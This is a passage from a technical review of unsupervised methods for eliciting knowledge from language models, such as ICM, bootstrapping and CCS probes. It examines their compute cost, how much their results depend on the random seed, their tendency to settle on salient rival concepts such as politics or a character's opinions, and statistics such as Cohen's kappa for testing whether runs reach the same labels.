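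If one of Shrivastava and colleagues' searches over 256 examples takes three hours, ten seeds take 30 hours. A single search over 2,048 examples would need 64 times as many runs of the model and take at least eight days, so ten seeds would take at least 80 days. Splitting the data into eight searches of 256 would cut the time for one seed to a day, but labels in different batches would no longer influence one another, so one batch could settle on a different concept from the rest.

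Bootstrapping is much faster because its compute grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Shrivastava and colleagues labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes with prompts of up to 128 examples, and in a few minutes with prompts of up to 32. Ten runs with different seeds would take less than seven hours at the slower setting.

### Simpler methods that do about as well

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether ICM's search is necessary. They measured how much of the gap between a model's score with no examples and its score with golden labels each simpler method closed. If a model scores 50% with no examples and 70% with golden labels, a method that reaches 65% closes 75% of the gap.

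The simplest method puts two randomly labeled examples in the prompt. The best method overall combines bootstrapping with logical consistency:

1. Ask the model about a random subset of the training examples, with no examples in the prompt.
2. Correct any contradictions among its answers.
3. Put eight of those answers in each prompt, half True and half False, and label a new subset.
4. Correct contradictions again, then use 128 of the new labels to prompt the model on the test questions.

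Both methods also have a fine-tuning version that labels 512 training examples, trains the model on them, and uses the updated model to label the next 512. The table gives the range across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

More rounds or longer prompts raised prompting accuracy by at most a point or two and did not improve fine-tuning. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap on datasets like Alpaca and GSM8K "is not a very high bar".

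If random examples, two rounds of bootstrapping and a long search all lead to similar accuracy, the intended concept may be so salient on these datasets that most starting points lead to it. Path dependence would then matter little there. The methods could also share the same mistakes, because they use the same base model and much of the same task wording, and the better ones use the same consistency groups. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the methods produce the same labels, since two methods that are each 90% accurate might agree on every example or disagree on a fifth of them.

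Bootstrapping, ICM and debate may also be more alike than they look, since Qiu and colleagues treat all three as related forms of coherence optimization. If that is right, their similar accuracy partly results from similar objectives, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be. Canavan and colleagues describe bootstrapping as similar to ICM in accuracy and as needing much less compute, but they are citing the work by Qiu and colleagues, and the two teams overlap, so this is not a second confirmation.

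The ICM rerun reached 75% on Alpaca but did not stay there, which is strange if the right concept is so easy to reach on that dataset. One plausible reason is that ICM feeds its labels back to the model hundreds of times, while this form of bootstrapping does so only twice. Bootstrapping also balances True and False in every prompt, which makes it harder for one label to dominate.

Results with larger training sets fit this explanation. With about 2,000 examples, the fine-tuning version labels four or five batches of 512 in each pass through the data, or about 12 to 15 over its three passes. With 30,000 examples, it labels about 59 batches in the first pass alone. At that size, some of Shrivastava and colleagues' runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes. They could prevent the collapse by generating all the labels once and keeping them fixed during training.

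However, models trained on fixed labels from bootstrapping or randomly labeled prompts gained nothing from the larger dataset, unlike models trained on golden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues also stress that they tested under ideal conditions, with balanced data and no other concept more salient than the right one.

### How leakage can make TruthfulQA runs agree

TruthfulQA is a poor test of agreement because its consistency rule reveals which answers share a golden label. Suppose a question has five candidate answers and the model judges each correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. With the answers grouped by label, the model could in effect take a majority vote on which group is true. It would then be right 84% of the time without judging individual answers any better.

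The rule also gives the search fewer chances to make a mistake, because with five answers per question it reduces 2,560 labels to 512 choices, one for each question. Two runs could agree on most labels because the rule ties the labels together, and this agreement would not carry over to a dataset without such groups.

Shrivastava and colleagues describe a second source of leakage, which arises when all the candidate answers to a question are false, as in the European cities example. Because the answers obviously contradict one another, labeling them all True may lower mutual predictability. The search can then find the correct labels without using any knowledge of the subject.

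They followed the same rule so that they could compare their methods with ICM, so the leak may have helped both.

### How much does mutual predictability matter?

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a quick experiment in a comment on Wen and colleagues' forum post about ICM. He used a probe instead of prompts, and looked for consistent labels that a probe could predict well on held-out examples. With 100 unlabeled training examples, he closed nearly all of the gap to a supervised probe.

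He later supervised the work by Shrivastava and colleagues and edited his comment to say he was "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The follow-up also found that CCS did about as well as his probe method on a few simple datasets. He thinks this makes sense because both methods look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the statements into two groups with a wide gap between them.

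Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of ICM and argue that it probably enforces complex relationships between labels that simple logical rules can't express. A commenter who thought consistency mattered more also credited the words in the task description, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness".

The experiments with simpler methods don't rule out Wen and colleagues' view. Bootstrapping never computes mutual predictability, but it predicts new labels from old ones, so it tends to produce labels that fit together, as Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are evidence against the need for a long search that explicitly maximizes the score. This eases the concern about path dependence, because a method with two rounds is much easier to repeat and check.

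### Later replications and applications

*Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a small, undated project by the GitHub user mychiffonn, also repeated the search. Four runs on 100 TruthfulQA examples gave accuracies between 56% and 60%. If the runs had made their mistakes independently, their accuracies would typically have spanned about ten points, so the runs may have shared many mistakes. But all four runs were less accurate than the base model with no examples, which scored roughly 65%.

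The project left out ICM's repair step and used different models, so it is not a close replication. The seed now in the code also differs from the one used for the published results. But mychiffonn saved the runs' intermediate results, so it might be possible to compare the runs' labels without repeating the search.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, who were not part of the original team, had more success with moral judgements. In their 2026 conference paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, they applied ICM to four base models. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Results were more uneven on ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral theories. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% to 86% on commonsense judgements but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian ones.

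They also report that ICM cut errors on statements about human rights from about 12% to 4%. This is weaker evidence because the test counts an error when a model fails to affirm that a group has a right, so a run that labeled every statement True would make no errors.

Alizadeh and colleagues show that ICM can work for other researchers and on other models, but they do not report seeds or the spread between runs. The amount of computation ICM needs again limited the work, so they used only 2,024 of Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgements.

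Mahbub and colleagues, who include one of ICM's original authors, describe repeating each search from several random seeds and keeping the labels with the highest score. This can help when a search gets stuck, but reporting only the best run doesn't show how much the runs differed. The number of restarts is also unclear, because they list a "num_seed" setting of 8, which could mean eight restarts or the eight starting examples that Wen and colleagues recommend. One search took four to six hours, and their survey data from 13 countries, split four ways, required 52 searches per model before any restarts.

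On that survey data, the labels found by ICM's search clearly worked better than random ones. A model prompted with ICM's labels was 71.7% accurate, compared with 70.9% for golden labels, 63.9% for no examples and 61.4% for random labels. Equally accurate but less coherent labels gave 67.0%, about five points below ICM's, although the gap given in the paper's main text is roughly eight.

Another of their experiments better shows how easily the search can change course. For the three countries where ICM did worst, Mahbub and colleagues supplied one correct human label in each of the four parts of the data, kept it fixed, and reran ICM. They compared three ways of choosing which question to ask, using the same seed throughout. These are the results for Nigeria.

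| Question chosen | Accuracy on test questions | Accuracy of ICM's labels | ICM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with the least predictable label in ICM's first run | 70% | 92% | 142 |
| The one on which the prompted model was least confident | 37% | 61% | 108 |
| A random one | 42% | 79% | 99 |

Mahbub and colleagues take this as evidence that the first method picks more informative questions, which is probably true but can't fully explain the scores. The human labels were all correct, and labels that are already 92% accurate would need few changes to agree with them. So the other two searches could probably have reached a score close to 142, but they stopped at around 100. This suggests that fixing a different label in each part of the data led the search to a much worse local optimum.

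More restarts might have found the better labels, but the highest-scoring labels are not always the best. Before Mahbub and colleagues added any human labels for Nigeria, ICM's score was higher than 142, yet accuracy on the test questions was 33 points lower.

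## Which concept does the search settle on when several fit the data?

ICM's highest-scoring labels may not be the most accurate ones, because the objective rewards labels for fitting together, whichever concept they express. When several concepts fit a dataset, the one the search settles on depends mostly on how salient each is to the model.

Wen and colleagues designed a test that ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentions the sun, and they always counted that poem as the better one. They asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A model that saw a hundred pairs labeled by the sun rule could probably learn it, so those labels might score well. But the phrase "better poem" gives no hint of the sun rule, and eight random starting labels are unlikely to give one.

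An accuracy of 50% does not mean that ICM's labels were random, because if ICM had sorted the poems by rhyme or mood, its labels could have been the same in every run and still matched the sun rule only half the time. To find out which concept a search has settled on, researchers also need reference labels for the rival concept.

### Stray words and a character's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, made this comparison for CCS, the probe method from 2022. They began with its loss. Let p⁺ be the probe's output when "Yes" follows a question and p⁻ its output when "No" does. The loss for that question is

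[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when one of them is zero. A probe could satisfy both conditions using any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters. It would output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms would then be zero for every question, which is the lowest possible loss, so the loss does not favor a probe that tracks truth over one that tracks the number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues also prove, for a slightly corrected loss, that one can turn any probe into one that sorts the questions in an arbitrary way, without changing the loss.

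These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, with 50 seeds per method. They compared CCS with two standard methods that do not use its consistency condition: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts the activations into clusters.

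In two experiments, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the third, it was to name the topic of a short text. The prompt for that task contained examples in which a character called Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism.

| Addition to the prompts | CCS over 50 seeds | PCA and k-means |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, after each review | Split, with many seeds sorting perfectly by the word | Sort by the word |
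| Alice's opinion of each review, chosen at random | Follow Alice, without a split | Follow Alice |
| Alice's wrong answers about companies | Almost half follow Alice on companies | Mostly give the correct topic |

In the first experiment, accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50% for all three methods, so the CCS runs that did not detect the stray word evidently did not detect the reviewer's opinion either. The third experiment shows the choice between two concepts more clearly, because the runs that did not follow Alice mostly classified the topics correctly. The runs differed only in the probe's starting weights, so their different results show path dependence in a very simple method.

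Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the second experiment. The prompt contains Alice's word ("positive" or "negative") and then a candidate answer, so a probe might detect only whether the two words match, and it ignores the review under either explanation.

### Stable and unstable mistakes

The search gave the same wrong labels on every seed for Alice's stated opinions, but its labels varied with the seed for her habit of answering wrongly about companies. This is probably because the leading concept scored further ahead of its rivals on the objective in the first case. Small differences at the start can decide between concepts that score about the same, but the search reaches a wrong concept from every start if it scores far higher than the others.

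The earlier two-concept calculation shows the same pattern. When the model favors party over truth by 20 to 1, 31% of starts still lead to truth, and two runs settle on the same concept only 57% of the time. At 10,000 to 1, every run labels the statements by party.

Judging prompts by agreement between seeds can therefore lead someone to reject a better prompt. A clearer prompt that cut party's lead from 10,000:1 to 20:1 would let some runs find truth, but the runs would then often disagree.

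PCA and k-means also made the mistake about Alice's stated opinions, so switching methods would not have exposed it. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA generally agree more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. They take this as a sign that the consistency condition contributes little.

Mutual predictability limits ICM's search to patterns the model recognizes, and truth is only one of these. Wen and colleagues are therefore partly right that adding it overcomes the objection to CCS. Labels based on the number of letters would score badly, because the model would not recognize the pattern. But labels based on Alice's opinions would score very well, because after a few examples the model could predict the rest with near certainty.

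Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect future methods too. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. They reject the reply, which they attribute to Collin Burns, that a model has few enough features of this kind for people to list them and pick out the one that represents what the model knows.

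Shrivastava and colleagues raise the related concern that simple elicitation methods may fail where a widespread human belief is wrong but consistent and salient. Such a belief will appear many times in the human text a model is trained on, so runs with different seeds might well converge on it.

### A professor, a party and a toxic comment

Canavan and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model to test a wider range of methods on more natural alternatives to the intended concept. The methods included bootstrapping, prompts with randomly labeled examples, CCS, PCA and *easy-to-hard generalization*, which trains a probe on an easy task with known answers in the hope that it will work on a harder one. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

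In the first dataset, drawn from GSM8K, each prompt showed one correct and one incorrect solution to a math problem and asked whether the first was more correct. Canavan and colleagues added a line in which a professor gives an answer that matches one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they instead added exclamation points and other punctuation to a randomly chosen solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. Changing a solution's tense changed accuracy by less than 2 points for most methods. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

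Labels that always followed the professor would be 50% accurate. If a method's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, every run might be following the professor on a third of the questions, or a third of the runs might be following the professor on all of them. The average is the same in both cases, but comparing seeds would reveal only the second problem.

The second dataset, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched political leaning better, except those from ensembles of PCA probes.

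Salience may be only part of the explanation. The wording of a statement often reveals its politics, but checking whether it is true can require facts that a model of this size hasn't learned. The model may therefore have labeled statements by politics because it mostly couldn't label them by truth.

The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains readers' comments from a news site. The methods did well at identifying toxic comments. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as closely as they matched sexual explicitness, or more closely.

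### How far the results apply to ICM

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping in place of ICM, so any conclusion about ICM is an inference. The bootstrapping results were also mixed. On LIAR, bootstrapping followed politics, but on Civil Comments, toxicity did not displace sexual explicitness.

ICM's consistency rule would allow the professor's labels. The professor supports exactly one of the two solutions, so if the prompt listed them in the opposite order, the label would change as the rule requires. ICM also feeds its labels back to the model many more times than bootstrapping does, which gives an early bias toward one concept more chances to grow.

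On the other hand, bootstrapping starts from the model's zero-shot answers, which may already lean toward the rival concept, while ICM starts from eight random labels. This could help ICM if the two concepts score similarly. It would help much less on LIAR if politics scores far higher there, because the same model produces the later labels, which would probably follow politics whatever the first eight were.

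### Lopsided datasets and questions without answers

Most benchmarks in this field contain roughly equal numbers of True and False examples. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. If every solution is correct, the right labeling marks them all True, which is also the degenerate labeling that these methods are designed to avoid. A method that must divide the data into two groups will then divide it by something other than correctness.

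As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than on a balanced set when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both methods did about as well as on a balanced set, or better. This is odd because both methods subtract one average activation from all prompts that end in "True" and another from all that end in "False". If every solution is wrong, every prompt ending in "True" makes a false statement, so the subtraction ought to remove the information about truth as well. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it.

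They also tested the methods on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The probe trained only on number comparisons scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same study, adds that performance was already low on balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length.

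In the last set of tests, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the opinions so that nobody could mark them objectively right or wrong. A good method would clearly separate right from wrong math solutions and give the opinions scores in between. The researchers measured the share of the variance in a method's scores that came from the math problems. This share is 50% if the scores have the same distribution on both parts, and it approaches 100% if the political scores all stay close to the middle of the math scores.

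No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, though some ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. If the average score is the same on both parts, then at 60% the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the math scores, so the methods were nearly as confident about political opinions as about math.

CCS and bootstrapping failed in different ways. CCS largely separated math from politics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping converged on marking all the politically liberal answers correct. Its labels thus followed mathematical correctness on the math data and political leaning on the political data, and someone who checked only the math labels would have found little wrong.

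### Combining many probes

If the most salient concept is wrong, a less salient one may be right. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA directions, and tried two ways of weighting the probes.

*Consensus weighting* uses no labels. It adds one probe at a time, with a weight of +1 if the probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. The negative weight keeps opposite probes from canceling out. The procedure can itself be path-dependent when probes agree only weakly, because the first few influence the signs of the rest. Adding random probes in another order could then produce a different ensemble. A consensus can also be wrong if most of the probes track politics.

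The other method weights each probe by how well it ranks the easy statements about numbers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. This should remove concepts unrelated to correctness, if a probe that works for numbers also works for the harder task. Canavan and colleagues also trained single probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.

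The PCA ensembles avoided politics on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. Avoiding politics on LIAR is a low bar, because labels that matched the facts 55% of the time and politics 52% of the time would pass. On the problems with the professor's answers, scaling every probe to the same variance made the ensembles worse, and a normalization method designed to remove distracting features did not appreciably help CCS or PCA. Canavan and colleagues conclude that combining methods sometimes helps, but not reliably.

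### Moral judgements

On GSM8K, a search that follows the professor has made a mistake, but on many moral questions people disagree about which labeling is right. Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM on 1,024 judgements from each of four parts of ETHICS and on their sample from Norm Bank. The reference labels record what people thought. Norm Bank's creators present it as a description of participants' views, not a moral standard. The ETHICS annotators lived in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its creators discarded ambiguous items. High accuracy therefore shows that ICM's labels match the majority view on fairly clear cases, but it gives little evidence about contested ones.

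Even on clear cases, results depended on the kind of judgement. Mistral 7B, a small open model, improved from 67% with no examples to 96% with ICM on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions. The largest Llama model reached 94% on questions about duty and justice, but 82% on utilitarian ones.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the wording of their utilitarian prompt may also contribute. They ask which of two statements is "more useful" and then have the model judge whether the first is "more pleasant". In the first statement of their example, a younger brother giggles all through a game of hide-and-seek. In the second, the game tires him out enough to nap without whining. The first is more pleasant, but the second is arguably more useful. A search could settle on either concept, and only one would match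 the reference labels.

The human-rights test has a similar ambiguity. It combines 213 social groups with 38 rights to make 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay. Such a statement can be read as a claim about what people deserve, which is true of every group, or as a description of the law, which is false in some countries. The models made significantly fewer errors when the statements used "should have the right" instead of "have the right". Alizadeh and colleagues take this to mean that models have learned human aspirations against bias, but the reason may be that "should" excludes the legal reading. The drop in errors under ICM could also partly reflect a move from the legal reading to the moral one. Without repeated runs, one can't tell whether another seed would have led to the same reading.

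A commenter who was replicating ICM tried it on a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas and asked the system to explain its labels every 100 calls. About halfway through the log, the explanations settled on a contrast between restraint, self-care and keeping to principles on one side, and assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end on the other. Sorting the dilemmas by whether honesty conflicts with kindness would also be sensible. The commenter compared the result to PCA because both pick out a major source of variation in the data.

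This was a single run, so another seed might have settled on a different contrast. The model's explanations also may not describe how it chose the labels. If they do, labels from before the halfway point may express another concept, unless the search later revised them.

The commenter's explanations for TruthfulQA suggest that more than one concept can fit even a familiar benchmark. One group contained true statements but also "nuanced or context-dependent" ones, while the other contained myths and exaggerated simplifications. If correct answers in TruthfulQA tend to be cautious, a search could score well by labeling statements for caution rather than truth. Including carefully worded falsehoods would distinguish the two concepts.

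### What the wording of the task can do

In the two-concept calculation, the task wording helps set the model's starting odds. In Wen and colleagues' Alpaca prompts, for example, every label appears beside the claim that one response is "more helpful and harmless" than the other. But such wording does not always determine which concept the labels follow. On LIAR, the prompts named factual correctness in every example, and the labels from most methods still followed politics.

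Small changes in wording can also affect the result when no obvious rival concept is present. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on Chinchilla improved when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, whether or not it presented them as instructions to a professor. The effect was less consistent on other models. They argue that a method for detecting what a model knows should not depend on such instructions.

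Another view is that the instructions help specify which concept to look for, since a base model could otherwise treat "true" as meaning "what people usually say". Even then, someone has to choose the prompt, and choosing the most accurate one requires golden labels. Farquhar and colleagues point out that without such labels, there is no principled way to decide which prompt best elicits a model's knowledge.

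Wen and colleagues propose that people write a set of principles, have ICM label which responses follow each one, and then check that the model has interpreted the principles as intended. The check is essential because two readings of the same principle can each produce coherent labels.

### Which side means True

A search may find the intended division but attach the names the wrong way around. Burns and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues, and Canavan and colleagues all used reference labels to choose the better naming of CCS's output. Fabien Roger did the same in a quick probe experiment, which he described in a forum discussion of ICM.

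Choosing the better naming for each run is reasonable for testing whether a probe has found the right division, but it hides instability in the naming across runs. A method that was 90% accurate in half its runs and 10% in the other half would appear 90% accurate every time. This choice also inflates the accuracy of uninformative labels, so random labels would average about 54% on 100 test examples.

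In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with Alice and the companies, half of the texts were about companies, so a probe that followed Alice would be right on one half and wrong on the other. Reversing its labels would only swap the two halves. They decided which label was which using only the other texts, so any errors about companies would show up as errors.

In ICM, the ordinary meanings of "True" and "False" help determine which group of statements gets which label, and the consistency rules may also help. The rules do not help with mirrored comparisons, such as those in Alpaca, because reversing every label still leaves exactly one statement in each pair True.

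TruthfulQA could be different. If a question has one correct answer and four different wrong ones, reversing the labels would mark four different answers True, which makes six contradictions under the published rule. But the reversed labeling satisfies the stricter rule that Shrivastava and colleagues describe, because that rule only groups the answers.

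## How can one test whether an elicited concept is stable?

Two runs can have equal accuracy and still disagree on many labels, so a test of stability has to compare the labels themselves. Runs that disagree on every label may differ only in the names they give the classes. Comparing runs requires no golden labels, so the test also works on tasks where nobody knows the answers.

### How far apart two labelings can be

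Let a and b be the accuracies of two labelings, and c the share of examples that both get right. With only two possible labels, the labelings also agree wherever both are wrong, so

agreement = 1 − a − b + 2c

The share c is at most the smaller accuracy and at least the larger of a + b − 1 and zero. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves the lower bound in a study of how compression changes a language model's answers. Agreement therefore lies between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. If the two labelings make their mistakes independently, agreement averages ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

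| Accuracy of both runs | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement with independent mistakes | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 100% |

The same agreement rate can mean different things depending on how accurate the runs are. Two runs at 95% accuracy that agree on 91% of the examples have almost unrelated mistakes. If two runs at 60% accuracy agreed that often, they would share nearly nine tenths of their mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, warns for this reason that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

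Cohen's kappa, a standard measure from the social sciences, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each run uses each label. Two unrelated runs that each mark half the examples True agree half the time. If each marks 95% True, they agree 90.5% of the time, but κ is still zero. If both mark everything True, κ is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero. Correcting for chance is worthwhile because these degenerate labelings would look perfectly stable under raw agreement.

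When both runs use True equally often, a κ of 0.36 is what one would see if the second run copied 36% of its labels from the first and drew the rest at random. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove this interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

One can also apply κ to correctness, scoring each label as right or wrong before comparing the runs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) do this in *Beyond accuracy* to test whether people and image classifiers fail on the same pictures. If two runs are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes, their κ for correctness is zero, but on a balanced dataset their κ for labels is 0.36, because both are usually right. Without golden labels, one can compute only the κ for labels, which can't distinguish shared knowledge from shared mistakes.

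Small datasets make κ noisy. For two balanced labelings of 128 examples that agree on 75% of them, κ is 0.5 with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15. If those examples are 64 mirrored pairs in which exactly one statement must be True, there are only 64 separate choices, and the margin grows to about ±0.21. Klein and colleagues recommend estimating such margins by bootstrapping, or recalculating κ on many random resamples of the data. When examples are logically related, one should resample whole groups.

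### Three runs on ten statements

In this invented example, five of ten statements are true.

| | Labels for statements 1 to 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Golden labels | T T T T T F F F F F | |
| Run 1 | T T T T F F F F F T | 80% |
| Run 2 | F T T T T T F F F F | 80% |
| Run 3 | F F F F T T T T T F | 20% |

Runs 1 and 2 are both 80% accurate, but they agree on only six statements, the fewest possible at that accuracy, and their κ is 0.2. Run 3 divides the statements into the same two groups as run 1 with the labels swapped, so the two have a κ of −1 and run 3 looks like a failure when judged by accuracy.

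To compare the divisions from two runs, one renames the labels of one run in whichever way gives the higher agreement. In *Clustering stability*, a review of research on algorithms that sort data into groups, von Luxburg (2010) calls the remaining disagreement the minimal matching distance. This distance is zero for runs 1 and 3, and 40% for runs 1 and 2. With two labels, agreement after renaming is always at least 50%, so 55% agreement means the divisions are almost unrelated.

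Another measure is the probability that two runs disagree about whether a random pair of examples belongs together. It doesn't depend on what the labels are called. If the runs agree on a share A of the labels, this probability is 2A(1 − A), which is the same for A = 0.2 as for A = 0.8.

Both the raw and the aligned figures are worth reporting. The aligned figure shows whether the runs found the same division. If it is high but the raw figure is low for some pairs of runs, the search reliably finds the same division, but the labels assigned to its parts vary between runs.

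### A test with many seeds

A reasonable test of a label search would go as follows:

1. Hold the data, model, prompt wording and settings fixed, and run the search twenty times with new random starting labels and a new order of updates each time.
2. Add a few runs that start from labels for a known rival concept, such as party, and from the reversal of a labeling the search has already found.
3. Score all the final labelings again on the same examples, averaging over several random prompt orders.
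4. Align the names and compute agreement and κ for every pair of runs.
5. Group the runs that largely agree, and compare the groups' scores.
6. Read the examples on which the groups differ.

The random starts show how often the search reaches each labeling. If all twenty runs reach the same labeling, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of further runs would end elsewhere. That limit falls below 5% with 59 matching runs, but is 63% with only three.

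The runs that start from chosen labels show whether the search can stay at a rival labeling once it is there, even if random starts seldom reach it. These runs should be left out when counting how often each outcome occurs.

Twenty runs are practical with bootstrapping but would take days with ICM, even on 256 examples. Rescoring the results takes little compute by comparison because it requires no search.

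Step 5 requires deciding how much two runs may differ and still count as the same. *Representative community divisions of networks* (2021) shows how much this decision can matter, using a network of political books that people bought together. An earlier method had found 11 kinds of division, many differing by only a few books, while a method that penalizes small variations more heavily found two. Publishing the agreement between every pair of runs lets readers apply their own threshold.

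The average agreement can't replace the grouping, because different groupings can give the same average. Suppose ten runs agree on 80% of the examples on average. Every pair might agree on about 80%, because each run makes different mistakes on borderline cases. Or the runs might form two groups of five, with 98% agreement inside a group and 66% between groups. von Luxburg calls the first pattern *jittering* and the second *jumping*. Jumping can change the concept, whereas jittering mostly affects individual labels, and von Luxburg suspects that jumping contributes more to instability in practice.

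If the runs form several groups, further runs can identify the cause. One set keeps the starting labels fixed and varies the order of updates, and another keeps the order fixed and varies the starting labels. If runs with the same starting labels nearly always end in the same group, the starting labels are the cause.

### What the groups mean

If all the runs form one group, the seed has little influence on the outcome. But the labels could still follow a concept far more salient than the intended one, as they followed Alice's opinions in the experiments on CCS.

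If several groups have equal scores, the objective doesn't favor any of them, but the effect of prompt order can make equality hard to judge. In the earlier calculation, reordering the prompt shifted the score of 100 labels by about 0.1 nats, as large as many differences of interest. Averaging over 16 orders would reduce the uncertainty in the difference between two labelings to about 0.035 nats. A gap of 0.15 nats, like the one between the correct and reversed labelings in the harmlessness example, would then be clear.

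A score gap between groups of labelings might still depend on the wording of the task. To test this, one can score one labeling from each group under several reasonable wordings. If the ranking changes with the wording, the choice of prompt determines which concept scores highest.

If the groups have clearly different scores, the search has fallen short in the lower-scoring runs. Starting a new search from the final labeling of one of those runs helps explain why. If the new search finds a better labeling, the original run stopped too early. If it doesn't, the starting labeling is probably a local optimum.

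Runs that agree on every label in the dataset may still have found different concepts. For example, truth and caution could produce identical labels on some datasets. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about errors. Two systems that use the same strategy must make the same errors, but systems that use different strategies can also make the same errors. To tell apart runs that found different concepts, one can train a model on each run's labels and compare the models on new examples where the two concepts differ.

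One can also test stability by varying the data. Von Luxburg describes comparing runs on overlapping random subsets, using only the examples that the subsets share. A concept that appears in every run on the full dataset but vanishes when a tenth of the examples are missing depends heavily on which examples happened to be collected. The size of the change matters, because a very small change trivially leaves the result the same and a large one can destroy the pattern under study.

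Some agreement between runs comes from the rules rather than the data. Von Luxburg discusses correcting for this by running the same procedure on data without any structure. For label search, one could replace the statements with unrelated text but keep the prompt format and the consistency groups. If those runs also agree with one another, part of the agreement on the real data comes from the format or the rules.

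### Keeping the best of several runs

The usual response to unequal groups is to run the search several times and keep the highest-scoring labeling. If 30% of runs reach the best basin, the probability that at least one of ten runs reaches it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A 95% chance of reaching the best basin requires 9 runs if 30% of runs reach it, 59 if 5% do, and 299 if 1% do.

Taking the highest-scoring of several runs helps only if the right concept has the highest score. Suppose a rival concept scores higher, but the search reaches it in only 10% of runs and finds the right concept in the rest. A single run is then right 90% of the time, but the highest-scoring of ten runs is right only 35% of the time. With enough restarts it is almost never right, so a weak search can give better labels than a strong one.

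Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*. They combined the answers of nine small language models to 1,560 questions without using an answer key. Their method assumes that each model gives the correct answer with some fixed probability, called its reliability, and otherwise picks at random among the other answers the group produced.

The method estimates the reliabilities by expectation maximization (EM). EM repeatedly uses the current reliabilities to compute the probability of each candidate answer, then sets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave. This process moves toward solutions with a higher likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers under the assumptions. The likelihood corresponds to the score in a label search, and the starting reliabilities correspond to the seed.

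Rozza and colleagues split the questions into training and test halves in ten ways and ran EM from 25 starting points on each split. Four starts gave every model the same reliability (0.3, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9), one based each model's reliability on how often it agreed with the most common answer, and twenty were random. They did this both with eight sampled answers per model, each counted as separate evidence, and with a single answer per model.

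| | Eight sampled answers per model | One answer per model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the usual solution | 247 of 250 | 184 of 250 |
| Accuracy of the usual solution | 75.0–79.5% | 71.3–74.5% |
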